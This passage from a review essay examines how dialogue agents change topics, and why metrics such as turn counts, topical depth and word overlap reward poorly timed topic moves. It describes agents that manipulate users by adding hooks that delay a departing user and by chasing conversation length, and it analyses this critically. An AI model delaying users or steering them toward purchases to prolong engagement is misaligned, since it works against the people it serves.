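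Xie and colleagues noticed that many topic changes began with a brief comment on what the other person had said, such as "I'm sorry to hear that", and they recommended that systems do the same. The agent that asked about films did almost exactly this, but it still asked its question too soon. Sevegnani and colleagues warn that systems could use smooth links between topics to manipulate people, for instance by leading them towards a purchase.

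### Judging whether a change was due

TIAGE's second test comes closer to measuring the placement of topic changes. A model had to predict, from only the conversation so far, whether the next turn would change the topic. Its F1 fell to 0.220. On average, about 3.5 of the 15 or 16 turns in a conversation changed the topic, so a program that picked the same share of turns at random would score about the same.

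Xie and colleagues concluded that dialogue systems struggle to decide when to change topic. The newer detection results don't overturn this, because the task was easier. Lee and colleagues let their model read up to three turns after the one in question, and Sinha and colleagues showed theirs the message in which the user switched topic. A current model would very likely predict topic changes better than the small 2021 model, but these studies didn't test that.

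Even a perfect score on TIAGE wouldn't show that a model can identify when a topic change is due, because the correct answer is whatever one person happened to do next. After a topic had run out, starting a new one, returning to the old one and saying goodbye could all have been acceptable. People also sometimes change topic badly. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that some people in these chats may have rushed through topics to exchange facts about their characters.

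Konigari and colleagues went further and treated departures from the main topic as something a system should correct. In their demonstration, two strangers are talking about fishing when one mentions coming from west Texas. The other is from there too, and is starting to say where they went to college when the system asks, "Do you want to go back to topic of fishing?" The topic had changed, but neither speaker had shown any sign of minding. Only 30% of the utterances in their annotated calls belonged to the major topic, so a system that corrected every departure would interrupt often.

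Counting topic changes doesn't show when one is due. In the calls that Soni and colleagues annotated, topics changed about once every 12 turns. Longer calls contained more changes, with a correlation of 0.74, but they also had more room for them, so this doesn't show that new topics kept people talking. In 62% of the calls, one speaker made at least two more changes than the other. An agent that introduces most of the topics therefore isn't unusual, though it may still introduce them at the wrong moments.

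### Which criteria annotators have covered

Annotators have labelled something relevant to each of the five criteria, but they have covered some much better than others.

| Criterion | What annotators have labelled | Agreement | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Placement | Where topics change | Kappa from 0.479 to 0.73 | Whether a change was due |
| Fit | How a sentence links two topics (Sevegnani and colleagues) | Alpha of 0.34 | Whether a move helps with what the user is trying to do |
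| Marking | Discourse markers and other cues (Riou) | No separate figure | Whether the speaker acknowledges a jump |
| Uptake | Accepted topics (Amoyal and Priego-Valverde) and failed changes (Soni and colleagues) | No separate figure | Whether the speaker then drops a declined topic |
| Closing | Leave-taking (Soni and colleagues) | No separate figure | Whether the other person respects a bid to leave |

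More agreement figures are available for where a topic changes than for any other judgment, but they don't measure whether judges agree that the previous topic was finished. Two judges could agree that the film question changed the topic and still disagree about whether the user had finished talking about her sister.

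## What current dialogue metrics reward in a topic move

Developers compare conversational systems by counting turns, classifying topics, comparing the wording of messages, or asking a person or a language model for a rating. Each of these methods scores some topic moves higher than others, whether or not its designers considered topic moves. Developers seldom check whether the user had finished with a topic when the system moved on.

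### The Alexa Prize

Several of these measures come from a 2017 Amazon contest for universities. *Conversational AI* (Ram, Gabriel and colleagues, 2018) describes the goal as a "socialbot" that could talk coherently and engagingly for 20 minutes about popular subjects such as sports, politics and fashion. When a customer asked an Alexa device to chat, the device picked one of the competing bots at random. At the end, it asked the customer to rate, from one to five stars, how they felt about speaking with that bot again.

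The average conversation lasted 12 turns, each made up of a user's message and the bot's reply. The 20-minute target gave teams a reason to have their bots introduce a new topic whenever the conversation slowed, even if the user was ready to stop.

In *On Evaluating and Comparing Conversational Agents*, Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues set out Amazon's measures and correlated them with the users' ratings. A correlation of 1 or −1 would mean a perfect relationship, and 0 would mean none.

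| Quality | Measure | Correlation with user ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engagement | Median duration of a bot's conversations | 0.81 |
| Coherence | Response error rate | −0.88 |
| Conversational depth | Average number of consecutive turns in one subject area | 0.73 |
| Domain coverage | Spread of conversations across subject areas | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Topical diversity | Number of different topic words | 0.07 (not significant) |

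Annotators marked replies that were incorrect, irrelevant or inappropriate, and Amazon calculated the error rate from their marks:

response error rate = number of incoherent responses / total number of utterances

Amazon measured domain coverage by dividing a bot's average entropy by the standard deviation of its entropy. Entropy is zero if a bot talks only about sports and highest if its conversations are spread evenly over all subject areas.

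Venkatesh and colleagues also treated the number of turns as a sign of engagement. They recognised that a conversation can run long because the bot keeps misunderstanding and the user has to rephrase, but after looking at a random sample, they thought this made little difference. They didn't discuss users who stay out of politeness. As a further check, they recruited more than 2,000 people to rate conversations for engagement, whose ratings averaged 2.4 stars, compared with 3 from ordinary users.

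*Topic-based Evaluation for Conversational Bots*, by Guo, Metallinou and colleagues, averages the ratings for each of 15 bots because ratings of the same bot varied so much. Its high correlations therefore describe differences between whole bots. Bots with longer conversations tended to have higher ratings (a correlation of 0.575), but depth correlated more strongly with ratings (0.707), almost as strongly as error rate did (−0.717). With only 15 bots, the difference between the correlations for length and depth could easily be due to chance.

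A bot that holds long conversations may also be better in other ways, so these figures can't show that prolonging a particular conversation pleases the user. Individual ratings were much harder to predict. Venkatesh and colleagues trained a model on about 60,000 conversations, using features such as wording, duration and number of turns, but its predictions correlated with the ratings at only 0.35.

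### How depth and breadth work

Guo and colleagues trained a program to label every message with a topic, such as music or politics. Thanks, greetings and similar remarks got the label "phatic". A turn is topic-specific if the user's message and the bot's reply share a topic, and a phatic message counts as part of the topic under way. Two or more topic-specific turns in a row on the same topic form a sub-conversation. If a conversation has *m* sub-conversations with lengths *l*₁ to *l*ₘ, then:

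depth = (*l*₁ + *l*₂ + … + *l*ₘ) / *m*

breadth = number of different topics that have at least one sub-conversation

In their example, a user asks to talk about music, names Bob Dylan, and says "Cool" when the bot describes him. When the bot asks if the user wants to know more, the user says no and asks for politics, and the bot offers news about Donald Trump. The three turns on music form a sub-conversation, but the one turn on politics is too short to count. Depth is therefore 3 / 1 = 3, and breadth is 1.

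The bot changed the topic as the user asked, but this added nothing to either score. If the user had given in and accepted more talk about Dylan, depth would have risen to 4. The formulas don't account for who chose a topic or who wanted to leave it.

Khatri, Goel and colleagues, in *Contextual Topic Modeling for Dialog Systems*, give an example where a bot benefits from ignoring a request. A user says "let's talk about politics", and the bot replies, "ok sounds good would you like to talk about Gucci?" The user says yes, and the bot describes the brand. Khatri and colleagues count a single turn as a sub-conversation, so the bot gets credit for a sub-conversation on fashion.

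Depth can also fall because of a good topic move. Suppose a user and an agent spend six turns on a recipe. The agent then says, "By the way, you wanted a reminder to ring the vet," and they spend two turns on what to ask. "By the way" marks the change of topic, and the user had requested the reminder. But depth falls from 6 / 1 = 6 to (6 + 2) / 2 = 4. Breadth rises from 1 to 2, so a developer would judge the reminder differently depending on which score they looked at.

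Labelling errors make depth even less reliable. The best topic classifier in Khatri and colleagues' comparison was right 74% of the time. One wrong label in the middle of a five-turn sub-conversation would split it into two sub-conversations of two turns each, and depth would drop from 5 to 2.

Depth did correlate with other judgments of quality. Khatri and colleagues asked annotators whether each reply was comprehensible, relevant and interesting, and whether they wanted to continue the conversation. Depth had a correlation of 0.80 with the combined answers on comprehensibility and relevance, and 0.77 with those on interest and wanting to continue. These annotators were reading other people's conversations, so they could say they wanted to continue without having to do so.

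Breadth correlated less strongly with users' ratings, at 0.512 across the 15 bots. Two of the six top-ranked bots had similar average ratings, 3.13 and 3.38, although the first used only 904 different topic words and the second used 3,159. Guo and colleagues point out that most users met a given bot only a few times and might not notice if it repeated itself. Users of a companion app would have more chance to notice.

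### Scoring the conversation about the surgery

The invented conversation about the postponed surgery has three turns. The first isn't topic-specific, because the user's message is about health and the agent's question is about films. In the second, the user says "Not really" and the agent suggests TV series. This turn is topic-specific, because her message is phatic and Guo and colleagues' classifier puts films and television under one topic. The third isn't topic-specific, because her remark about the burning dinner and the agent's reply are both phatic. A sub-conversation needs more than one topic-specific turn, so breadth is 0 and depth has no value. Under Khatri and colleagues' looser rule, both would be 1 because of the second turn, in which the agent replies to a refusal.

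Other measures compare the wording of messages. *AgenticAI-DialogGen* (2026), which generates conversations for testing the memory of language models, uses BERTScore to measure "conversational flow" between consecutive turns. BERTScore compares words by their meaning in context. The paper also measures topic consistency with Self-BLEU, which scores how much words and phrases recur across turns, and treats a higher score as a sign of less topic drift.

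BERTScore is too complex to work out by hand, but a cruder measure shows the principle. It divides the number of different words that two consecutive messages share by the number of different words in the two combined. If the user writes, "The hospital has postponed my sister's surgery again," and the agent replies, "The waiting must be awful. By the way, seen any good films?", the messages share one word, "the", out of 18, so the score is 1/18, or about 0.06.

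The agent gets its highest score for the reply that makes it harder for her to leave. "I've got to go, dinner's burning" and "Before you go, there's something I've been wanting to tell you" share "I've", "to" and "go", which are 3 of their 13 distinct words, for a score of 0.23. "Not really" and "What about series?" share no words and score 0.

Suppose the agent instead replies, "The waiting must be awful. How is your sister taking it?" The user says more about her sister, and the agent asks a follow-up question. When the user says her dinner is burning, the agent answers, "Go! Talk soon."

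| Measure | Original conversation | Revised conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turn count | 3 | 3 |
| Topical breadth | 0 | 1 |
| Topical depth | No value | 2 / 1 = 2 |
| Word overlap, first reply | 1 / 18 = 0.06 | 1 / 18 = 0.06 |
| Word overlap, last reply | 3 / 13 = 0.23 | 1 / 8 = 0.13 |

Breadth and depth favour the better conversation, while turn count is the same for both. If the original user had stayed to ask what the agent wanted to tell her, turn count would have favoured the worse conversation. Word overlap gives both first replies the same score because it treats "sister" and "sister's" as different words. BERTScore would probably match the two words, but it does not measure whether the user wants to leave.

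The next table compares the scores for the original conversation with the five criteria.

| Criterion | Problem or merit | Turn count | Breadth and depth | Word overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Placement | She hadn't finished with the surgery | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Fit | The film question doesn't follow from the surgery | No effect | The turn doesn't count as topic-specific | Same score as the question about her sister |
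| Marking | "By the way" acknowledges the jump | No effect | No effect | Slightly lower: 1 / 18 instead of 1 / 16 |
| Uptake | The agent tries series after she declines films | Counts as a turn | Counts as a topic-specific turn | 0 |
| Closing | The agent delays her | Rises if she asks what it wants to say | No effect | The agent's highest score |

None of these measures would change if she had finished talking about the surgery before the agent asked about films. The response error rate could reflect the difference, because annotators can call a reply inappropriate, but they would have to notice the problem themselves.

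### Human labels for topic errors

Some researchers give annotators more precise questions. Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, collected 400 typed conversations between students and four chatbots. Annotators then marked whether each of the bots' replies showed any of 16 behaviours, including four to do with topic:

- "Irrelevant" replies interrupt the current topic with unrelated information.
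- "Ignore" means that the reply ignores what the user just said.
- "Follow-up" replies explore or ask about ideas from the previous turn.
- "Topic switch" means that the reply introduces a new topic.

These labels separate an interruption from a mere change of topic. Annotators judged that about 10% of replies ignored the user and that 10–20% included something irrelevant, depending on the bot. Both behaviours helped predict how students rated their conversations.

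The frequency of topic switches distinguished the bots better than that of irrelevant replies, differing significantly in five of the six pairs of bots compared with two. But Finch and colleagues don't list topic switches among the behaviours substantially related to quality. This fits the finding that people change topics often and usually without trouble.

An annotator would probably mark the film question as both irrelevant and a topic switch. The agent's last reply is harder to label, because it acknowledges that the user is leaving and does not yet introduce a topic. None of the 16 behaviours covers keeping a user talking after they have said they must leave.

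*Integrated taxonomy of errors in chat-oriented dialogue systems* (Higashinaka, Araki et al., 2021) includes a "topic transition error", where a system changes topic without reasonable explanation. In one example, a user is talking about playing the clarinet and the system asks, "Well, what bread do you like?" The change doesn't count as an error if it follows an utterance that acknowledges the previous topic. For instance, a system asks whether the user plans to watch the Olympics, the user says yes, and the system remarks that it's a good day for hot pot.

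This exemption is a rough version of the placement test, since the question about the Olympics has been answered. But it could also apply to the badly placed question about films, which follows an acknowledgement that the waiting must be awful.

Another category, "unclear intention", covers replies that are on a relevant topic but don't show why the system is making them. This is close to the question "why that now", and annotators had trouble telling these replies apart from topic transition errors. In one conversation, a user says that getting used to death is scary, and the system soon remarks, "Watermelons don't grow on trees." Some annotators saw an abrupt change of topic, while others sensed a connection but couldn't tell what the system meant.

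The taxonomy grew out of an earlier version that classified errors using theories of human conversation. That version drew on adjacency pairs and Paul Grice's maxims, which describe how cooperative speakers behave. When two experts applied it to 599 faulty replies, their agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.186. Kappa was 0.362 for a version based on comments about real errors and 0.567 for the integrated taxonomy.

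Higashinaka and colleagues suggest that Grice's maxims were hard to apply to talk with machines because it contained so many errors. The five criteria could face the same problem, since they also come from research on human talk. But the integrated taxonomy kept adjacency pairs, which come from that research too, in categories such as "ignore question". The difficulty may therefore depend less on whether a category comes from research on human talk than on how precisely it defines what annotators should look for.

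One error category, ignored greetings, includes missed closings, as when a user says, "I will go then," and the system replies, "Hello." This category made up at most 0.2% of the errors in any system. The taxonomy has no category for a system that understands the goodbye and tries to delay it. Annotators also labelled only replies that most people had already judged faulty, so the study can't show how often annotators using the scheme would mark a good topic change as an error.

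### What "open-domain" tests sample

The conversations that researchers choose to score also affect which topic moves look good. Doğruöz and Skantze (2021), in *How “open” are the conversations with open-domain chatbots?*, examined a test in which crowdworkers chatted with Meena, a Google chatbot, without instructions about what to discuss. Two annotators sorted the first 50 conversations by kind of talk, such as gossip, making plans or talking about problems. Both classed 44 as mainly small talk.

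Doğruöz and Skantze also classed 49 of 50 conversations between two people as small talk, so the bot's limitations can't explain the small talk in its conversations. Strangers told only to "just talk" usually make small talk. Doğruöz and Skantze conclude that such tests show how a system handles small talk, and suggest calling these systems "small talk chatbots" unless developers test them more widely.

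In a pilot study, one tester held 16 kinds of conversation with both Facebook's chatbot Blender and a human stranger. The tester kept to the intended kind of talk even when the replies made no sense. Ten judges then compared the transcripts in pairs, with five judges for each pair. The judges believed that both transcripts came from chatbots. They rated which was more coherent, which sounded more human and which they would prefer for a long conversation, on a scale from −3 (definitely Blender) to 3 (definitely the human).

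The median rating for coherence was 3 in 13 of the 16 kinds of talk. The human's advantage was smaller for gossip and persuasion. Judges complained of abrupt interruptions and frequent topic changes in Blender's conversations. For instance, when the tester tried to decide with Blender how to spend 1,000 dollars together, Blender eventually asked, "Do you have any pets?"

In an earlier evaluation, judges preferred the best version of Blender to a human in 49% of comparisons. Doğruöz and Skantze contrast this near-tie with their own results and suggest that the wider range of talk exposed the bot's weakness. However, their judges also gave the human a median of 3 for small talk. Their pilot therefore doesn't show that Blender did worse outside small talk, and some of the difference must come from other features of the study.

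The study was also small, and its only tester knew which partner was the bot. Blender dates from 2020, and a current chatbot would handle the decision about money much better. But the argument about sampling doesn't depend on how good Blender was. People tolerate jumps between topics in small talk, so a test that contains little else will rarely show whether an agent would ask about films after hearing bad news from a hospital.

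### Model judges and the meanings of drift

Many recent benchmarks use a language model as the judge. Developers can ask it almost any question about a whole conversation, so what it rewards depends on the question they choose. *TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1 to compare a model's reply late in a conversation with its reply to the same request sent without the earlier turns. GPT-5 Chat's reply in the conversation won only 40.2% of these comparisons, which suggests that earlier turns made its answers worse. The simulated user always asked about related topics, so the score is weak evidence of how a model handles a change of topic.

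Judges can also disagree about the same material. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) tested whether models kept to the requirements of a research brief while a user pressed for changes such as "make it more novel". On a 0-to-4 scale, GPT-5.4 scored the models' proposals an average of 0.535 points lower than Claude Opus 4.6 did. Both judges found that pressure made the models stray from the brief, so their comparisons were more reliable than their absolute scores.

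Human raters were stricter than the model judge. Of the 486 items both assessed, the raters marked 27 requirements as violated and the judge marked none. If a judge can miss a violation of a written requirement, developers shouldn't assume it will notice when an agent interrupts someone.

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis* (2023) tested a judge against human labels for nine of the behaviours in Finch and colleagues' scheme, using 1,634 replies that people had labelled twice. To test how well a judge assesses the placement of topic changes in the same way, researchers would need labels for whether each change was due.

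Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 often report "drift", but they use the word in at least four senses.

Sinha and colleagues observe that most work on longer conversations assumes the user never changes the subject. *KnowMT-Bench* (2025) places an unrelated question before a series of factual ones, then measures the effect on the answers. The factual score rose from 17.7% to 20.5%, but the hallucination score also rose, from 3.8% to 4.8%. In *PrivDrift*, three models leaked users' secrets in 39–55% of conversations, and adding more unrelated exchanges, up to six, didn't reliably reduce the leaks.

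Kruthof's models drifted from the task without forgetting it, since they could nearly always repeat the requirements they were failing to meet. *Drift No More?* looks for this kind of drift in conversations with simulated customers who have fixed goals, such as exchanging an item.

In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) had one model begin a conversation and another write the last reply. Switching models changed the success rate on an instruction-following test by between −8 and +13 percentage points, so "drift" in this study can be an improvement.

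In *CONVODRIFT*, Kotalawala, Dilranga and colleagues (2026) built 15,727 conversations in which a user repeatedly asks for a text to be rewritten, for example to make a tweet more casual. The content is meant to stay the same throughout.

| Benchmark | What it scores | Does it measure topic? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sinha and colleagues | Detecting a user's change of topic | Yes, but not the agent's own moves |
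| *AgenticAI-DialogGen* | Repeated wording across turns | Indirectly |
| *KnowMT-Bench* | Facts and hallucinations after an unrelated question | No |
| *PrivDrift* | Leaked secrets after unrelated turns | No |
| *Drift No More?* | Divergence from a goal | No |
| Kruthof | Keeping to a research brief | No |
| Khraishi and colleagues | Accuracy and instruction-following after a change of model | No |
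| Kotalawala and colleagues | Changes of tone | No |

An agent could do well on all eight benchmarks and still ask about films too soon. When these benchmarks include a change of topic, the user or the researchers introduce it, and the model has to respond to it.

### Scale, cost and repeatability

Metrics can cover far more talk than conversation analysis can. Amazon had hundreds of thousands of ratings, while Button and Casey printed about thirty extracts. Developers need to know how often an agent makes a mistake, which a few extracts can't show. With Finch and colleagues' labels, they can find that a bot ignores its users in about one reply out of ten.

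Automatic measures, such as counting turns, also cost almost nothing, even for a million conversations. Annotators took a median of 15.2 minutes per conversation to apply Finch and colleagues' final set of labels. At 20 dollars an hour, the rate paid in the study, that is about 5 dollars per conversation, or 2,000 dollars for all 400. Rating a conversation as a whole took only 2.8 minutes, but those ratings gave less distinct information about what had gone wrong.

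A program that counts turns or shared words also produces the same score every time it runs on the same transcript, so a developer who changes how an agent introduces topics can score the old and new versions in the same way. Conversation analysts would need to read every new transcript to find out whether the agent now interrupts less often, and they might disagree with each other.

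## What recordings of people talking with machines show

When a boy says "daddy" a second time, he shows that his father should have replied the first time. Users' reactions could similarly show that a machine's topic move was out of place. Conversation analysts have recorded people talking with machines for decades, but few of their studies are about topics. Mlynář, de Rijk and colleagues (2024) reviewed 53 studies published between 1994 and 2022 in *AI in situated action*. Of these, 27 were about robots, 13 about voice interfaces, and only two about chatbots.

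Six of the studies were mainly about openings or closings, and four more touched on them. Only 11 of the 53 studies used recordings of interactions that would have happened without the researchers. The search ended in December 2022, just as chatbots built on large language models were reaching the public, so later work has to cover those chatbots.

### Starting something new with a smart speaker

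For *Voice Interfaces in Everyday Life* (2018), Porcheron, Fischer and colleagues gave five households an Amazon Echo each for a month. A recorder beside each Echo kept only the last minute of sound until somebody said "Alexa", then saved that minute and recorded the next one. This produced over six hours of audio with 883 requests. The printed extracts all come from one family, the Kents, about a week after they got their Echo.

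The Kents are eating dinner on Mother's Day when Susan says, "I'd like to play beat the intro in a minute," a game in which players identify songs from their first few seconds. Her son Liam says "oh no", and his father, Carl, reminds him what day it is. Susan has prepared her family for the change of activity, but when she speaks to the Echo she says only its name and an instruction. Later, while Susan is looking up another game, her daughter Emma starts telling the Echo to resume some music, and Susan says, "No, hold on a minute."

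The family members hold one another to norms about when to start something new, even when they are talking to a machine. Nobody seems to think the Echo itself needs a phrase like "by the way" to mark a change of topic. This fits the unrelated commands that people give ChatGPT, and it suggests that users mark a change of topic for listeners who might mind it.

The family notices when the Echo fails to reply. After Carl's request is met with five seconds of silence, Emma remarks, "Nope, she didn't like that." Porcheron and colleagues take this to suggest that the family treats the Echo's silence as a sign of trouble, much as they would a person's, although users allow for the second or more that the Echo normally needs to respond.

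When Emma tries the same request, the Echo asks whether she wants to hear a station for "B B Intro". She says no, and it answers "Alright" and doesn't offer the station again. Even a simple device can show basic uptake of a refusal if the refusal is plain enough.

The device has more trouble with "Set us a family quiz". It apologises that it can't find the answer to the question it heard, although Susan gave an instruction. Between people, such a reply might lead them to discuss what the first speaker meant. The Kents ignore the mistake and try other wordings until "enable family quiz" gets a useful response. Porcheron and colleagues object to calling such products "conversational" and conclude that people fit the device into their conversations without treating it as a participant.

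The Echo speaks only after someone addresses it, so the recordings can't show what the Kents would have done if it had asked about their holiday plans halfway through dinner.

### When any sound can count as a turn

In *Everything Counts*, Rudaz, Broth and Mlynář (2025) compared videos of people talking with two very different machines. In 2022, museum visitors talked with Pepper, a robot that followed scripted rules. In 2025, people at home used ChatGPT's advanced voice mode while playing cards or reading the newspaper. In both settings, people adjusted what they said because the machine might respond to anything it heard.

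Many voice agents detect speech, wait for a silence of a certain length, and then reply. They don't check whether the speech was a complete turn, so they may stop talking to answer an "uh huh", which usually means that the listener wants them to go on.

An agent that answers all speech would also interfere with the ways people end a topic gradually. If it gives a full reply to each "yeah" or "mm hm", the topic keeps going. It would also answer the last "bye", so the user would have to switch it off or leave without replying.

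Voice agents can also mistake a pause for the end of a turn. Rudaz and colleagues cite research on voice assistants for people with dementia, in which a short pause mid-sentence often prompted the assistant to start a new turn. An agent that makes this mistake could choose a suitable next topic and still introduce it too early. Better methods, which predict the end of a turn from wording and intonation, already existed in 2025 but were almost absent from commercial products. Newer voice modes may have fewer of these problems.

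### Walking away from a robot

Only two of the 53 studies examined closings, and both involved robots. According to Mlynář and colleagues, Licoppe and Rollet (2020) found that some people prepared to leave by saying "okay" or explaining that they had to go. Others walked off without any closing. Some made a pre-closing move, as they would with a person, but left the robot no time to respond.

Sabine Payr (2010) studied one person who used a rabbit-shaped robot as a health coach for ten days. The person sometimes said goodbye and gave a reason for leaving, and sometimes waited for the robot to finish. Over time, the person more often left without a closing, which Payr thought looked more like turning off a machine. The study had one user and few endings, so it only illustrates how habits might change.

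These users seem to have treated the robot sometimes as a conversational partner and sometimes as an object. An agent therefore can't count on a warning before a user leaves. It also has little reason to treat an abrupt departure as rude, or as a lull to fill with a new topic.

### Why a lack of complaints proves little

Users' reactions are a less reliable guide to norms if people don't bother to object to a machine. In an experiment by Corti and Gillespie (2016), which Mlynář and colleagues describe, people who were told their partner was a chatbot asked it to clear up misunderstandings significantly less often than people who thought they were talking to a human. A user who doesn't object to a strange question about films may have found it acceptable, or may not have expected better from a machine.

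Answers can be misleading too. In another study from the review, people interviewed by a robot first repeated or rephrased whatever it hadn't understood. If that didn't work, some used commands such as "skip", and others changed their answer to one that would move the robot's script along. Anyone who counted replies would mistake the changed answers for cooperation. Similarly, a user who tells an agent that she likes comedies may have found that any answer gets her past the question.

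People may also continue a conversation for reasons unrelated to its quality. Lenny is a telephone system that plays recorded lines to telemarketers and other unwanted callers, who believe they have reached a person. It first sounds willing to talk, then sounds as if it has trouble hearing and speaking. The calls last just under ten minutes on average, although Lenny doesn't understand what the callers say. The callers have a strong reason to stay because they hope to sell something, so their patience doesn't show what ordinary users would tolerate. Still, the calls show that a machine can prolong a conversation without making any well-judged topic moves.

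The recordings suggest that users hold machines to human norms selectively. People notice a missing reply and sometimes explain why they are leaving, but they also give commands without preparation and walk away mid-exchange. None of these studies shows how users react when a chatbot raises an unconnected topic unprompted, which would be the most direct evidence for or against the placement and marking criteria.

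### When models write both sides

Developers who lack recordings of users can ask a language model to play the user. This helps only if the model opens, continues and ends conversations roughly as people do. *Can Large Language Models Simulate Spoken Human Conversations?* (Mayor, Bietti and Bangerter, 2025) tested whether models could produce realistic telephone calls. The study compared 200 calls from Switchboard with about 200 conversations from each of six set-ups, using GPT-4, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and two smaller models. The prompts matched the human calls in topic and in the speakers' age, gender and education.

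| Feature | Human calls | Generated calls (range of averages) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turn at which the set topic began | 12 | 4.3 to 10.3 |
| Words per turn in the main part | 14 | 17 to 84 |
| Similarity in meaning of consecutive turns, early in the topic | 0.57 | 0.57 to 0.84 |
| Closings that contained "okay" | 83% | Almost none |

The human speakers took longer to reach the topic the organisers had given them. Some discovered that they knew each other, and others were curious about where the call was coming from. But few transcripts included a complete opening, so the human figures for openings come from only 52 calls.

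The GPT-4 and Claude conversations were also more cohesive than human talk. In one GPT-4 set, 24% of turns began with "absolutely". Consecutive turns became more similar in meaning as these conversations went on, which didn't happen in the human calls. A metric that rewards similarity between turns would therefore score the artificial conversations above the real ones. People evidently keep a conversation coherent with less similarity between consecutive turns.

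When closing conversations, the models left out the step that gives both speakers a last chance to raise something. Four of the six set-ups included an instruction to use "okay", but the models mostly used it as an adjective, as in "that's perfectly okay", and almost never to move towards goodbye. The simulated strangers often arranged to meet, whereas a human caller might say "see you soon" only as a courtesy.

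Some generated conversations had no closing. In one GPT-4 set, only 136 of about 200 reached one. But the prompt asked for 50 turns and told the model not to start closing too early, so the missing closings aren't good evidence that GPT-4 couldn't finish a conversation.

Mayor and colleagues also asked people to tell the human transcripts from the generated ones. When the excerpts had at least 400 words, judges thought that 64% of the human ones and 29% of the generated ones were human. When the excerpts had only the first four turns, the figures were 44% and 38%, a difference that could be due to chance. Many of the oddities in generated transcripts, such as starting turn after turn in the same way, only become apparent over a longer stretch, so a test that samples a few turns may miss them.

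The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may imitate telephone calls better. Each conversation was between two invented people, so the study doesn't show how any of the models would treat a real user. Its clearest lesson is that a simulated user who agrees with nearly everything will seldom turn down a topic, so tests that rely on one will seldom show what an agent does after a refusal.

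Simulating when a person will leave a conversation may be just as hard. Ivey, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Real or Robotic?*, gave models the start of a real exchange between a person and a chatbot and asked them to write the person's next message. The models could also indicate that the person wouldn't reply, and the study measured, among other things, how often they ended the conversation when the person had. Mayor and colleagues report that the models had trouble predicting these endings.

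### What transcripts leave out

Companies hold most records of people's conversations with agents, and outside researchers rarely see them. Users also have the most reason to keep conversations private when topic moves matter most, such as when they talk about illness or loneliness. Analysts therefore depend on volunteers, who know that researchers will listen to their conversations. Mlynář and colleagues found no study that focused on teenagers.

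A chat log also omits whatever happens away from the keyboard. The recordings from the Kents' dinner table include laughter, objections and instructions to eat, while a log of the Echo's input and output would contain little more than a series of failed requests. A log might show that a user took four minutes to answer a question about films, but not whether she was cooking, crying or deciding whether to reply.

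Users adapt to machines, which makes the remaining evidence harder to interpret. The review describes people who learned to leave longer gaps before answering a robot because it had kept talking over them. A transcript would then show fewer overlaps, though the robot had not improved. Similarly, if an agent changes the subject whenever users mention their worries, users may stop mentioning them, and their later conversations will contain fewer bad topic moves. Recordings of a user's first few conversations would help to separate the agent's skill from the user's.

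### Testing one action at a time

When there are few recordings of a particular moment in conversation, researchers can create that moment themselves. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024), in *Interactive probes*, argue that developers can rarely learn what to fix from ratings of "humanness", "coherence" or "fluency". They propose probes that test sequences of actions longer than a single reply but shorter than a whole conversation. Their first probes concern storytelling and repair, which is how people deal with problems of hearing or understanding.

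The same approach could test uptake. A probe might go as follows:

1. The tester chats with the agent until it offers a topic, such as films.
2. The tester replies "Not really" and adds nothing.
3. The tester records whether the agent drops the topic, asks about it again, or offers a similar one, such as television series.
4. If the agent persists, the tester repeats "Not really" and records the next turn.

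People commonly try once more after someone declines a topic such as films, so the agent should fail only if it persists after the second refusal. The tester's replies should come from a fixed script, because a model playing the user might agree to discuss the topic.

The probe also needs a comparison in which the tester answers eagerly, for instance with "Yes, I saw a great one on Sunday." Suppose an agent drops the topic in 80 of 100 conversations after two refusals. If it also drops the topic in 75 of 100 conversations after two eager replies, it changes the subject often, whatever the user wants. If it drops the topic in only 10 of the conversations with eager replies, the developer can be much more confident that the refusals caused it to do so in the others.

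Scoring would be fairly easy because judges would only need to decide whether the agent was still pursuing its topic, not guess whether the user had finished with an earlier one. Developers could also rerun the probe after every change to the agent, which they can't do with a recording of a family dinner.

The result would depend on the reply, though. "Not really" is a fairly clear refusal, while a bare "yeah" might come from someone who hopes for another question, like the caller with the injured finger. An agent trained to pass only this probe might drop the topic whenever a user replies briefly. To guard against this, a tester could run a second probe by mentioning an injury, answering the agent's first response with "yeah", and recording whether the agent asks what happened.

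## Systems rewarded for long conversations

An agent that drops a topic after two refusals would do well on the uptake probe, but a pushier agent might score higher on conversation length. Developers can use conversation length to choose between two versions of an agent or to train one. Both uses favour topic moves that get another reply, whatever the user's reason for replying.

### The arithmetic of one more reply

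Suppose a user replies to each of an agent's turns with probability *p*, and otherwise leaves. The agent always has one turn. It has a second with probability *p*, a third with probability *p*², and so on, so the expected number of agent turns is:

1 + *p* + *p*² + … = 1 / (1 − *p*)

If *p* is 0.80, the expected conversation length is 5 turns. If the agent ends each turn with a question or a hook that raises *p* to 0.85, the expected length rises by a third, to 6.7 turns. The increase is the same whether users welcomed the question or only answered it out of politeness.

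The same increase in *p* lengthens conversations more when they are already long. Raising *p* from 0.50 to 0.55 lengthens the average conversation by 11%, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 doubles it, from 10 turns to 20.

An agent rewarded for length has most to gain from a hook when the user is about to leave. Suppose a user who has just said that she must go has a 10% chance of replying to a plain goodbye and a 30% chance of replying to "Before you go, there's something I've been wanting to tell you." If a reply leads to another five agent turns on average, the hook adds 0.2 × 5 = 1 turn. If she were instead absorbed in a subject and already 95% likely to reply, even a hook that guaranteed a reply would add only 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 turns.

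### XiaoIce and turns per session

Microsoft released the companion chatbot XiaoIce in China in 2014. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that the chatbot had reached 660 million users. Its designers measured success by the number of conversation turns per session and optimised the whole system for it. The average session lasted 23 turns.

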